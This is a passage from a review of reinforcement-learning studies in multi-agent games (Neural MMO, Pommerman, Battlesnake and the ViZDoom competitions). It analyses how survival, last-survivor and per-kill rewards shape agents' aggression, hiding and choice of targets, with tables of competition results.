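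Suarez and colleagues tried to train agents to choose both a target and an attack style, but they describe those runs as preliminary. They published maps of neighbour values and of where attacks took place, but did not count victims by health, strength or behaviour.

### When the network picks the target

In the next version, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Neural MMO v1.3*, replaced the reward of 1 per tick with a single penalty of −1 at death. The change sounds large but makes little difference to what the agents should do. For an agent that dies after T ticks, the two returns are

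1 per tick: (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

−1 at death: −γᵀ

Adding 1 to the second and dividing by 1 − γ gives the first. As long as the discount factor is the same and the game continues until the agent dies, any policy that does better under one reward also does better under the other. The researchers did change the agents' incentives by lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortened the horizon from about 100 ticks to 20 and left less reason to remove future threats.

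The 2020 version let the network choose its targets but added rules about who could attack whom. On the map used for training, agents still couldn't attack recent arrivals. On a larger map, agents could attack only those within a fixed distance of their own combat level, so a strong agent couldn't attack a much weaker one. The trained agents learned basic foraging and combat, but the researchers again didn't report whom the agents attacked.

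The 2021 version of the game provides better evidence. The network scored every visible agent and selected a target at random, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen. The reward was still only −1 for dying, and the researchers set the entropy bonus to zero, so nothing in the training objective rewarded agents for attacking or acting randomly. This version also had scripted non-player characters (NPCs). Passive NPCs are weak and run away, neutral ones fight back if attacked, and hostile ones hunt nearby players.

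On maps of 128 × 128 tiles with up to 256 agents, the agents first learned to find food and water and to explore. Then they learned to fight one another, and their average lifetime fell. Finally, they learned to single out passive NPCs, which don't fight back but provide combat experience and drop equipment.

This is the clearest case in the 2019–2021 research of trained agents choosing victims that posed no threat. The attacks served a purpose, since armour helps an agent survive, and the victims were not rival players. But the case shows that a survival reward can lead agents to seek out the defenceless, as the theory predicts when the defenceless carry something useful.

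The same study measured how often agents killed other players. In the table below, each type of agent plays against copies of itself on the smaller maps.

| Agents | Trained or scripted | Average lifetime in ticks | Players killed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Trained | 132.1 | 0 |
| Fighters | Trained | 51.9 | 1.00 |
| Foragers | Scripted | 252.4 | 0 |
| Fighters | Scripted | 76.5 | 0.69 |

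The trained fighters averaged one kill each. Since every agent in their world was a copy of the same agent, this suggests that nearly every fighter was killed by another. They lived only 39% as long as the trained foragers, which could not attack. The gap was wider on maps of 1,024 × 1,024 tiles, where fighters lived an average of 57 ticks and foragers 356.

The scripted agents allow a cleaner comparison because the fighters and foragers used the same rules to find food. The fighters also attacked nearby agents they rated as weaker and ran from stronger attackers. They lived less than a third as long as the foragers. The researchers note that adding a useful skill can lower everyone's average reward because it also makes opponents more dangerous.

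The survival reward did not make the trained agents peaceful. They attacked on sight, even though they would all have lived longer without fighting. The situation resembles Kehagias's two-player shooting game, where peace is best for both players but breaks down if either shoots even occasionally.

We can't tell from kill counts alone whether these agents would also have killed a rival that never attacked. One could test this by putting a few peaceful agents among the trained fighters and counting how often the fighters killed them when food was plentiful. The 2021 tournaments mixed trained agents with scripted foragers, but the researchers reported only overall skill ratings, which were 1,150 for the trained fighters in the table, 900 for the scripted foragers and 1,500 for the scripted fighters. They later improved the trained fighters, whose rating rose to 1,600.

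### Teams and points for defeating players

Putting agents into teams made fighting harder to learn. In another 2021 experiment, Suarez and colleagues divided 128 agents into teams of four with a shared reward. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers blocked attacks between teammates and added a reward for attacking other agents. Each team then learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs. Because the agents were rewarded for attacking, this behaviour is only weak evidence about the effects of a survival reward.

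The public competitions moved further from rewarding survival. The first, in 2021, awarded points for milestones such as obtaining armour, crossing the map and defeating other players. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which took place at the 2022 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and received 1,679 submissions. Each match was a free-for-all between 16 teams of eight agents on one map for 1,024 ticks, so each agent had seven allies and 120 opponents.

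Teams earned points for four tasks: exploring, foraging, obtaining equipment and defeating players. A team received 4 points if one of its agents defeated one player, 10 points for three and 21 for six, and only the highest level counted. The other tasks used the same scale, so the maximum was 84 points.

Agents could earn points for no more than six kills, and a second kill earned points only if a third followed. Within that limit, killing a harmless player earned as much as killing a dangerous one. Agents got no direct reward for staying alive, but they had to live long enough to complete their tasks.

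Because the four tasks had equal weight, teams could do equally well with very different amounts of fighting. Chen and colleagues compare four entries that scored close to 68.79 points. One entrant, zhangzhang, scored highly for defeating players but poorly for equipment, which suggests its main tactic was killing other players. Another, kongkong, did better at foraging and equipment.

The top five entries in the competition ranged from scripted to fully trained by reinforcement learning. Scripted entries improved faster at first, but trained ones overtook them, and did so sooner when the opponents were stronger. A high score for kills does not by itself show that an agent learned to attack, because in some entries a person had written the rule for attacking.

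The winning entry, passerby, explored much more against weak opponents than against strong ones. Its agents may have avoided dangerous rivals, or strong opponents may have killed them before they could travel as far.

### A closing fog and half a point per kill

The organisers returned to survival for the third competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Liu, Suarez and colleagues (2023) describe two main changes in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*. The score now depended mainly on how long a team survived, with a bonus for defeating other players. A damaging fog also closed in from tick 240 by one tile every 16 ticks, as in a battle royale.

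The eight teams whose last members lived longest received 10, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, in that order, and the other teams received none. A team also earned 0.5 points each time it struck the final blow against a player, but nothing for defeating NPCs.

Coming first instead of second was therefore worth as much as eight kills. This favoured caution less than it might seem to, because there were so many players to kill. The survival points in a match added up to 32, whereas kills were worth about 64 if players, rather than fog or hunger, killed nearly all of the 128 agents. Even if players killed only half of them, kills would be worth as much in total as survival.

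According to Liu and colleagues, most entrants nevertheless avoided aggressive fighting because they thought the 10 points for surviving longest would give them a decisive lead. The winner, realikun, pursued more kills and took first place in every track. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious teams were at a disadvantage later in the match, when fighting became unavoidable, while an aggressive team could grow strong enough to defeat everyone and survive to the end.

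This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing how the leading entries earned their points. Nobody removed the kill bonus to see whether realikun's policy would still have attacked as much. The half points, the strength gained from fighting, or both could have led to the attacks. The results also don't show how many of its victims were dangerous.

The other leading entries differed in what they fought as well as how often. doublez rarely fought powerful NPCs, which Liu and colleagues describe as avoiding unnecessary fighting. passerby was more aggressive and earned more combat points than doublez. But it took more damage and survived less well, so its aggression was not enough to win, even with a bonus for every kill.

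Most entrants used reinforcement learning. A few submitted scripts, which did well early on but fell behind by the end. One entry, which came fifth, learned by imitating recorded play from a trained policy because no human recordings were available. Only three entrants won all ten of their test matches against 15 teams trained by the organisers.

These built-in teams also show, on a small scale, how reward changes aggression. The organisers first trained agents with general rewards for skills such as attacking, gathering and escaping the fog, and called them "reckless". Further training with an extra reward produced "ruthless" agents, which were hostile but cooperated better with their teammates. Adding penalties to the reckless agents instead produced "coward" agents, which avoided high-level NPCs, moved to the edges of the map and shot at approaching opponents for points.

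The coward agents never struck first at a more capable rival. This is one of the few descriptions in the Neural MMO literature of trained agents considering a rival's strength before attacking. But the penalties could have produced this behavior directly, and Liu and colleagues do not list the penalties. They also do not report how often the agents made unprovoked attacks on weaker rivals.

### Assigned tasks

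The next version of the game dropped survival as the common goal. In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) argue that such a broad objective leads to dominant strategies. They report that agents specialised little within teams and failed to use all of the game's systems. The new version lets researchers assign a separate task and reward to each agent.

Two of Suárez and colleagues' programming examples show how a task can directly give an agent a reason to attack others. In one, an agent makes progress by killing players. The first kill counts for 0.16 of the task, the second for 0.06 and the third for 0.36, and the task is complete after ten. In the other, one agent receives a reward when a particular other agent dies, so attacking that agent would be worthwhile even if it were harmless and at the far end of the map. The examples illustrate the software, and the researchers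 did not use them to measure behaviour.

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, August 2025) describes a competition that tested the task system. Each agent received a task at the start of an episode, such as reaching a location, acquiring an item or skill, or defeating other agents. The competition used 1,297 training tasks and 63 evaluation tasks, most of them hard.

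The organisers first tested each entry in a world where it controlled all 128 agents. They then put the nine best entries together in one world, with 14 agents each. The top five were all trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of tasks they completed and their designers' choices about fighting.

| Entry | Tasks completed among copies | Tasks completed among rivals | Treatment of fighting in training |
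|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru (joint winner) | 17.09% | 25.21% | Rewarded a range of game events, including causing damage |
| Yao Feng (joint winner) | 16.56% | 24.88% | Rewarded damage but blocked attacks on neutral NPCs |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% | Gave a very small bonus for killing enemies |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% | Rewarded gains in health and penalised losses |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% | Kept the default rewards |
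| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% | Used the default rewards and training bonuses |

Yao Feng blocked attacks on neutral NPCs because the entrant had noticed that these attacks often led to the agents' deaths. Neutral NPCs fight back only when attacked, so the trained agents were starting fights they could have avoided. Some of these attacks may have been worth the risk, because a defeated NPC can provide experience and equipment. But blocking them was part of a joint-winning design, so they were probably harmful on the whole.

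This looks more like unfinished learning than a preference for causing harm. Training was limited to eight hours on one powerful graphics processor, and bonuses for dealing damage could encourage agents to take bad fights. Along with the ban, Yao Feng changed the network, the number of maps and several rewards, among other things, so the final score doesn't show how much the ban helped.

The Takeru team tried a similar idea with players, discouraging its agents from damaging other players to help the agents live longer. This brought no significant improvement, and the team left it out of its final version. The attacks may have been useful or already rare, or the deterrent may also have made agents worse at tasks that required kills. The team gave no figures that would distinguish these possibilities.

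Saidinesh's kill bonus was only 0.00056, compared with 0.01 for harvesting an item and 0.03 for giving an item or gold to another player. One gift was worth more than 50 kills. An entry's ranking doesn't show the effect of such bonuses, because the designers also changed their networks and training settings. Mori's agents came fourth even though a coding error turned the intended penalty for dying into a small reward.

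Staying alive remained useful whatever the task. Across 86 submissions, Choe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between an entry's rank for average lifespan and its rank for tasks completed. All of the top five entries completed more tasks in the mixed world than among copies of themselves, and they note that strong opponents can hinder an agent. They didn't report how much of this effect came from attacks and how much from competition for resources.

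Later research has mostly used Neural MMO for other purposes. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) introduced Meta MMO, a collection of smaller games built on Neural MMO, and trained one network to play several of them. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied whether maps were fair, using a tiny map with two players and no combat. Its agents could hurt each other only by reaching food and water first.

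*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents in Neural MMO for the survival of others according to how closely related they are. In its example, type A agents are partly related to both B and C, which are adversaries. Type A agents might try to make peace between them, but they might also help one wipe out the other, even though neither directly threatens type A. This would keep one related group alive instead of letting both destroy each other. The paper suggests that agents could learn these behaviors, but it reports no experiment showing that they do.

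## Pommerman and the reward for being the last survivor

In Pommerman, the four-player bombing game that Resnick and colleagues introduced in 2018, agents rewarded for being the last survivor commonly learned to stop laying bombs and wait. One would expect them to attack instead, since an agent can't win while any rival is alive.

### Ten-step bombs and the value of a draw

Four players start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board. Some walls are permanent, while wooden walls block the paths between players until someone blasts them away. At each step, a player moves one cell, stays still or lays a bomb where it stands. The bomb explodes after ten steps, and its flames spread in four directions, killing players, destroying wooden walls and setting off other bombs. Each player starts with one bomb and gets it back after the explosion. Half of the wooden walls hide power-ups, which give a player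 an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs. A kicked bomb slides one cell per step until something blocks it.

The free-for-all ends when at most one player is alive or when the game reaches its step limit, usually 800. The game is a draw if it reaches the limit or if the last players die on the same step. In competitions, Resnick and colleagues replayed drawn games. If the replay was also a draw, they played again on a shrinking board until somebody won.

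The reward differs between studies. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) gave agents 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner*, Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020) used the same values. In *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave 1 for a win and −1 for anything else, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

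The reward for a draw affects whether an agent should wait for the time limit. If four equal players fight until one is left, each wins a quarter of the time and loses the rest. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each averages 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. A draw worth 0 is better, so an agent that can safely reach the time limit should fight to the finish only if it would win more than half the time.

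Scoring a draw as −1 removes this incentive, but discounting can partly restore it. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) scored draws this way in a two-player version of the game. A companion paper on the same version, *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), gives a discount factor of 0.999. At that rate, a penalty of −1 counts as −0.45 at the start of the game if it comes at step 800 and −0.98 if the agent dies at step 20, so an agent that doesn't yet know how to win still does better by losing late.

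### How agents kill themselves

Bombs are the only weapon in Pommerman and the only way to open a path to the other players. They are also very dangerous to the player who lays them. Resnick and colleagues note that laying bombs is strongly correlated with losing, even though an agent has to lay them well to win.

Gao and colleagues calculated the danger for an agent that is still exploring at random. They assumed that the agent has just laid its only bomb and then picks randomly among five actions (staying still or moving in one of four directions), while everything else on the board stays the same. The agent makes nine choices before the bomb explodes, so there are 5⁹, or about 1.95 million, equally likely sequences.

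The researchers counted how many of these sequences end on each cell, working forward one step at a time. To get a cell's count after t steps, they added up the counts from one step earlier for each cell from which an action leads there. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The bomb's cell needs separate treatment because an agent that steps off the bomb can't step back onto it.

If an agent has walls on two sides, three of its five actions keep it on its bomb (standing still or walking into either wall). If it acts at random, the chance of staying there nine times in a row is (3/5)⁹, or about 1%. Most of the danger comes from stepping off the bomb but still being beside it when it explodes.

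| Situation | Chance that the agent's own bomb kills it |
|---|---|
| Centre of an empty board | 16% |
| The four starting corners of a typical board | 38%, 38%, 39% and 46% |
| Dead end of a corridor, with a long-range bomb | Certain, except for one sequence in 1.95 million |

The empty board is the best case, and it never occurs in a real game. At a risk of 40% per bomb, a random agent lays an average of 2.5 bombs before one kills it. Gao and colleagues suggest that an agent may well need eight bombs to clear a path to its rivals. A random agent's chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, and even if it does, it earns no reward until all three rivals are dead.

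Laying a bomb usually leads to a penalty within about ten steps, while any benefit comes much later and depends on many other actions. A learning algorithm that compares each action's results with the average will therefore quickly make bombing less likely. The agent could learn to lay bombs and escape, but it rarely survives long enough to receive the reward for winning this way.

Rivals make the problem worse by killing themselves. Gao et al. and Kartal et al. both call Pommerman's reward "deceptive" because an agent often wins through an opponent's mistake, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever the agent was doing. If three rivals each lay eight bombs, and each bomb has a 40% chance of killing the rival that laid it, all three will kill themselves about 95% of the time. An agent that stays out of reach would then win without doing anything. The wooden walls around its corner protect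 it until a bomb destroys them.

*Automated Gaming Pommerman*, a student report by Singh, Dhull and colleagues (2019), describes an agent that hid in a corner and seemed to be waiting for the other players to eliminate themselves. But they observed only about five episodes, all of which the agent lost, so the report is not good evidence about how often agents hide or whether hiding works.

### Getting agents to attack again

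One remedy is reward shaping. Resnick and colleagues found that two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), did not learn to play successfully against the game's scripted opponent, SimpleAgent, without a shaped reward and very large batches of experience. Gao and colleagues used these extra rewards:

| Event | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Killing an opponent | 0.5 |
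| Picking up a power-up | 0.01 |
| Blasting a wooden wall | 0.01 |
| Entering a cell not visited recently | 0.001 |

The kill bonus changes the incentives considerably. Killing all three rivals earns 1.5 in bonuses, more than the 1 for winning. If four equal players fight to the finish, the first death raises each survivor's expected reward from −0.5 to −0.33, a gain of 0.17. The killer alone also gets a bonus of 0.5, about three times that gain. If an agent trained with this bonus attacks, we can't tell how much of its aggression comes from the last-survivor reward.

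Even this bonus is too small to make laying bombs worthwhile for a beginner. If the penalty for dying is 1 and a bomb has a 40% chance of killing the agent that laid it, the bomb needs an 80% chance of killing a rival to break even. At the start of a game, that chance is almost zero because the rivals are behind walls.

Gao and colleagues therefore also made bombs safer to use by filtering out actions that would leave the agent unable to escape an explosion. For each action, the filter calculates how many steps the agent would need to reach a cell beyond the range of every bomb, and removes the action if the agent couldn't get there in time. The policy then chooses among the remaining actions.

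They trained agents with PPO against three opponents that never moved. An agent won only if it killed all three within 800 steps. An agent trained without the filter never won in five days of training, which covered 5,000 rounds of 80 games each. An agent trained with the filter learned to break through the walls, approach the opponents and kill them.

Other researchers used demonstrations. Resnick and colleagues trained agents to imitate SimpleAgent, and these agents won at least as often as SimpleAgent. Singh and colleagues did something similar with about 600,000 recorded observations and reported wins in around 25% of games. But SimpleAgent attacks because handwritten rules make it lay bombs when an opponent is near. An agent that copies these attacks hasn't learned from the last-survivor reward that attacking is worthwhile.

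A demonstration can also provide a curriculum, a series of training tasks that get harder. In another 2018 project, Resnick and other researchers created one from a single recorded game by starting training episodes from different positions in it. The resulting agents laid bombs and kicked them at opponents. The researchers report a high success rate for this tactic, which they say even human beginners don't attempt. Kicking the bomb probably also makes agents less likely to kill themselves, since it slides away from the agent that laid it.

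Search programs can avoid the exploration problem by simulating possible moves before choosing one. Boney and colleagues chose moves for all four players with a search program that had access to the whole board, then trained a network to imitate the program using only what a player can normally see. They also blocked moves that led straight into flames. They report that the search found effective strategies and that the network learned them from a few hundred games.

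A search program also won the first free-for-all competition, in June 2018. The entry from a team led by Yichen Gong combined search with handwritten rules and won 22 of its 35 matches. An improved version of the scripted baseline came second with 8 wins.

### What the win rates mean

Resnick and colleagues report that a SimpleAgent playing against three other SimpleAgents wins about 20% of games. Each would win 25% if there were no draws, but about 20% of games are draws. A learned agent that wins 20% of games against three of them is therefore about as good as they are.

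| Agent | Opponents | Free-for-all result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | Three SimpleAgents | About 20% wins |
| Agents of Resnick and colleagues trained by imitation | SimpleAgents | About 20% wins or better |
| Agents of Gao and colleagues trained with the filter | Three SimpleAgents | 42% wins, 14% draws, 45% losses |
| Gong's search program | Other competition entries | 63% wins |
| Agents of Sun and colleagues trained to predict opponents' moves | Opponents that did not learn | Average reward of 0.84, or about 92% wins |

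Gao and colleagues' figures combine three trials of 100 games. Their agents won about twice as often as a SimpleAgent, despite training only against opponents that stood still. Sun and colleagues' agents seem much stronger, but the two win rates aren't directly comparable because Sun and colleagues' results come from the training checkpoint with the best average performance, and the opponents may have been different.

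Most later work moved to the two-against-two version. The 2018 NeurIPS competition used that version, according to *Developing a Successful Bomberman Agent* (2022). *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (Huynh, Cao and Wu, 2024) also presents a training system for team play.

### A failure to explore, or a good strategy?

Agents may stop laying bombs because random exploration kills them so often that they never discover how useful bombs are. Alternatively, they may have learned that it's better to let their rivals fight, because an attacker takes all the risk while the other survivors share the benefit.

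The agents' skill with bombs links these explanations. If there are four equal players and a bomb always kills either the agent that laid it or one rival, laying a bomb improves an agent's chance of winning only when its risk of dying is below 25%. A 40% risk lowers that chance from 25% to 60% × 1/3 = 20%, while a 16% risk, as on the empty board, raises it to 28%. So an agent that uses bombs badly should wait, while one that can escape reliably should attack.

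With only two players, the clumsy agent should attack as well, since the bomb raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. These figures overstate the benefit of bombing because they don't include the chance that a bomb misses.

Waiting may therefore be correct for an unskilled agent but still keep it from improving, because an agent that never lays bombs doesn't get the practice it needs to make attacking worthwhile. In self-play, this problem is likely to be strongest early on, when the agent's rivals are also killing themselves.

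The experiment with motionless opponents is the best evidence that exploration is an obstacle. These opponents couldn't threaten the agent or take advantage of its fights, so a skilled agent had good reason to attack them. Adding the filter turned complete failure into success without changing the reward or the number of rivals. However, Gao and colleagues report only success rates for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the agents without the filter were hiding or still blowing themselves up.

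Kartal and colleagues observed passive play even in a two-player version of the game, which has no bystanders. On an 8 × 8 board, a simple search program rarely killed itself but often failed to kill a motionless opponent, so many games ended in draws. A draw scored −1, the same as a loss, so the program gained nothing by drawing. It simulated only a limited number of steps ahead, probably too few to plan a kill.

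Neither experiment shows that waiting is a mistake against three capable rivals. Gao and colleagues' filtered agents did well against SimpleAgents, but they may have won many of those games by surviving while the SimpleAgents killed one another. The researchers did not count how many opponents their agents killed.

A direct test would compare two agents that both use the filter, one that plays normally and one whose bombs destroy walls but not players. If the second agent won just as often against three SimpleAgents, attacking rivals would bring no benefit. Researchers could repeat the test with one, two and three opponents. If agents hold back because bystanders share the benefit of an attack, they should attack less as the number of opponents rises, even after they have learned to escape their own bombs. If the problem is exploration, the filter should restore attacks in all three cases.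 Changing the value of a draw from 0 to −1 would show how much of the waiting comes from the scoring.

### Whom the agents attack

Gao and colleagues report wins, draws and losses, and the main text of Sun and colleagues' paper reports average rewards. Neither describes which rivals the agents attacked. Resnick and colleagues describe agents kicking bombs at opponents but don't say how the agents chose which opponent to target.

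Singh and colleagues give inconsistent descriptions of another agent, which learned partly from demonstrations. They write in one place that it blasted walls and collected power-ups instead of attacking, but in another that it eliminated an average of one SimpleAgent per game. They again watched only about five games.

In theory, a good player should attack the strongest rival unless that is too risky. This is hard in Pommerman because all four players start with the same equipment and, as Boney and colleagues point out, the power-ups a rival has collected are hidden. Kartal and colleagues note that an agent can work them out by comparing successive views of the board, if it can see the whole board. An agent that doesn't keep track has little basis for telling a strong rival from a weak one.

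Distance is much easier to observe. SimpleAgent bombs opponents that are close to it. *A Fast Evolutionary adaptation for MCTS in Pommerman* (Panwar, Chatterjee and Dube, 2021) describes a search program for four-player games that used eight features of the position to guide its simulations. The only feature about rivals was the distance to the nearest enemy. Learned agents may also mostly attack whoever is nearby, but that is a guess. Testing it would require recording who laid each fatal bomb, how well equipped the victim was and whether the victim had been threatening the attacker.

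Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that agents can learn to kill helpless opponents. The filtered agent learned to seek out and kill all three opponents, which never moved or laid a bomb. They posed no physical danger to the agent, but they still threatened its chance of winning because it could not win while any of them was alive. The kill bonus gave the agent another reason to attack.

### Battlesnake

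Battlesnake is another game that rewards the last survivor. *Battlesnake Challenge* (Chung, Luo and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical game as having three to five snakes on a square board. Each snake starts with 100 points of health and loses one per turn. Eating food restores a snake's health to 100 and makes it one cell longer. A snake dies if it runs out of health, leaves the board, or hits its own body or another snake's. In a head-on collision, the shorter snake dies, or both die if they are the same length.

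A longer snake can kill a shorter one head-on with no risk from the collision itself. A last-survivor reward therefore makes short snakes attractive targets, even when they pose no danger to the attacker. In a game with several snakes, a head-on collision between snakes of equal length is a bad idea because it kills both and helps only the others.

Chung and colleagues gave each snake −1 for dying, 1 for being the last alive and 0.002 for each turn it survived. Winning is worth 2 more than dying, which equals the reward for surviving 1,000 turns. The survival reward still gives a snake a slight reason to delay its final kill, which would end the game. Ignoring discounting, waiting another 100 turns earns 0.2, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the snake's risk of losing by less than 10 percentage points.

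In Battlesnake, as in Pommerman, agents often killed themselves early in training. The leading cause of death was trying to reverse direction, which makes a snake run into its own body. The average number of these moves fell from about 10 to 3 after roughly a million training steps, even without an extra penalty. The snakes lost nothing by giving up reversing because it is useless in Battlesnake, whereas a Pommerman agent that gives up bombs loses its only weapon.

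The researchers suggest four kinds of human guidance for training snakes, one of which encourages snakes to kill others by eating or trapping them. They warn that this could make snakes too aggressive. But they tested only guidance about avoiding walls and reversals. They measured how long games lasted, how often snakes made forbidden moves and how well snakes scored against one another. They did not report how many snakes died in attacks or whether longer snakes hunted shorter ones.

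## Shooter games and the reward for each kill

In a deathmatch, killed players soon return, so agents lose most of the reasons for caution they have when the reward is for being the last survivor. Much of the evidence comes from Doom, a 1993 shooter, and from ViZDoom, a research platform on which programs play Doom from the screen image.

### Scoring in the Doom competitions

*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two public contests for such programs, held in 2016 and 2017. Each had two tracks of ten-minute matches. One track used a map that the designers could study in advance, and in 2016 its only weapon was the rocket launcher. The other used maps that were new to the programs, which in 2016 started with pistols and could search for better weapons. The programs received only the information a human player would see, including their own health and ammunition.

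The score was the number of rivals an entry killed minus the number of times it killed itself, often by firing a rocket at a nearby wall. An entry lost no points when a rival killed it. In 2016 it also lost almost no time, because killed players returned immediately. In 2017 the organisers made them wait ten seconds, partly to encourage survival and partly to limit the points that strong entries could collect from weak ones.

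That wait allows a rough estimate of how many points an agent lost by dying. Marvin, the 2017 winner on the known map, scored 248 points in 100 minutes and spent about 35 of those minutes waiting to return. It therefore scored about 3.8 points per minute while alive and lost about 0.6 points during each ten-second wait. An entry this good would still gain points overall from a fight that was sure to end in one kill and one death.

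In 2016, the game made respawned players invulnerable for two seconds and placed them as far from everyone else as possible. The matches therefore provide little evidence about how agents treat the players least ready to fight. The same is true of Neural MMO, which gives newcomers immunity.

### How the entries learned to fight

An untrained agent rarely kills anyone, because it has to find an enemy, aim and hit it with a slow rocket. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added smaller rewards when they trained Arnold, which came second on both tracks in 2016. ("FPS" stands for first-person shooter.) Arnold used one network for fighting and another for moving around the map:

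| Network | Rewarded for | Penalised for |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Kills; picking up health, weapons and ammunition | Killing itself; losing health; firing or losing ammunition |
| Navigation | Picking up items; distance travelled | Walking on lava |

Before settling on this design, Lample and Chaplot trained a single network, and the resulting agents fired constantly, relying on enemies to walk into the shots. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, while a large one stopped the agents from firing at all. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents could not reliably recognise enemies, which seems to be why they fired indiscriminately. During training, they had the game report whether an enemy was in view, and trained the network to predict this as well as to choose actions. After 65 hours, the best agent trained this way had more than four kills per death, compared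 with fewer than two without the extra signal.

*Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) describes the training of F1, which won 10 of its 11 matches on the known map in 2016. F1 began training against weak opponents on a small map, and the training then became harder. Clyde's designer rewarded kills and pickups and penalised self-kills. IntelAct, the 2016 winner on the new maps, learned to predict how each action would change measurements such as its health and ammunition, and chose the action with the best weighted combination of predicted changes.

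Some entries did not learn when to attack. TUHO learned to move around, but its designers trained an image detector on labelled examples and wrote a rule that made the agent turn towards any enemy in view and fire. So its 424 kills on the known map in 2016 are not evidence of what a kill reward teaches.

### Kills, self-kills and wasted shots

The table shows the top two entries and the last-placed entry on each track. The number of times rivals killed each entry is the total deaths that Wydmuch and colleagues report minus self-kills.

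| Track | Entry | Kills | Self-kills | Times killed by rivals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1 | 597 | 38 | 375 | 559 |
| | Arnold | 532 | 119 | 98 | 413 |
| | Ivomi | 149 | 727 | 111 | −578 |
| 2016, new maps | IntelAct | 297 | 41 | 42 | 256 |
| | Arnold | 167 | 3 | 2 | 164 |
| | WallDestroyerXxx | 2 | 11 | 145 | −9 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin | 315 | 67 | 146 | 248 |
| | Arnold2 | 314 | 69 | 222 | 245 |
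| | AlphaDoom | 139 | 30 | 251 | 109 |
| 2017, new maps | Arnold4 | 275 | 0 | 220 | 275 |
| | YanShi | 275 | 2 | 184 | 273 |
| | DoomNet | 84 | 22 | 199 | 62 |

On the known map in 2016, rivals killed F1 nearly four times as often as they killed Arnold, but F1 still won by 146 points. Arnold was safer largely because its designers had programmed it to crouch all the time and the other entries could not aim up or down. The organisers disabled crouching the next year, and rivals then killed Arnold's successors more than 200 times on each track.

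Self-kills accounted for 34% of all deaths on the known map in 2016, or 22% without Ivomi, which was responsible for almost half of them. In 2017, the share on the known map was 18%. On the new maps, where entries used rocket launchers less, it was 16% in 2016 and 6% in 2017. People also kill themselves with rockets. When Lample and Chaplot had 20 people play against Doom's built-in bots for three minutes, the players died an average of 8.3 times and caused 3.6 of those deaths themselves.

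In 2017, the organisers found that about half of the 10,201 attacks on the known map took place with no other player in view. For individual entries, the share of attacks made with another player in view ranged from 35% to 64%. Wydmuch and colleagues note that human players hardly ever fire when nobody is in view. They also saw that unfamiliar wall textures triggered bursts of firing in some entries.

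The agents also often walked past one another without attacking, and they did not chase rivals who had left their field of view. Wydmuch and colleagues attribute this to a lack of memory. The shots at walls and the missed chances to attack are weak evidence of what the reward favoured, since an agent that fails to notice a rival, or forgets it, cannot decide whether to attack it.

### Hiding and the kill-to-death ratio

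Lample and Chaplot measured their agents by kills divided by deaths. They worried that this ratio favours "camper" behaviour, in which a player stays in one area and waits for enemies, so they also reported the number of kills.

A fight raises an agent's kill-to-death ratio only if it brings more kills per death than the agent has averaged so far. Suppose an agent averages five kills per death and can enter a fight with an 80% chance of a kill and a 20% chance of dying. The fight is worthwhile under the competition's scoring, but it would bring only four kills per death, so an agent scored by its ratio should avoid it. The higher its ratio, the more fights the agent has to avoid, and the fights that remain are against rivals who can barely shoot back. Scoring by the ratio therefore encourages attacks on helpless players as well as hiding.

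The following results come from 15 minutes of play per map against built-in bots. The figures for new maps are averages over three maps the agent had not seen in training.

| | Known map, fighting network only | Known map, with navigation | New maps, fighting network only | New maps, with navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects picked up | 14 | 46 | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
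| Deaths | 36 | 25 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Self-kills | 15 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Kills per death | 4.64 | 5.52 | 3.12 | 6.94 |

On the new maps, navigation improved both the ratio and the number of kills. On the known map, it raised the ratio but reduced kills by 17%. Under the competition's rules, the agent would have scored 152 there without navigation and only 128 with it. Lample and Chaplot explain that the map was small and full of bots, so the agent didn't need to look for enemies. The gap may be partly luck, since the test lasted only 15 minutes, but it shows that which agent ranks higher can depend on the measure used.

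The ratio did not cause the hiding either, because Lample and Chaplot used it only to evaluate agents, not to train them. Agents with a single network camped, perhaps because the penalties for losing health and ammunition made waiting attractive, particularly where enemies soon arrived anyway. Adding a second network reduced camping more or less by design. That network took over whenever no enemy was in view, and it had trained without enemies, with rewards for picking up items and covering distance. An agent built this way keeps moving even when it would do better to wait.

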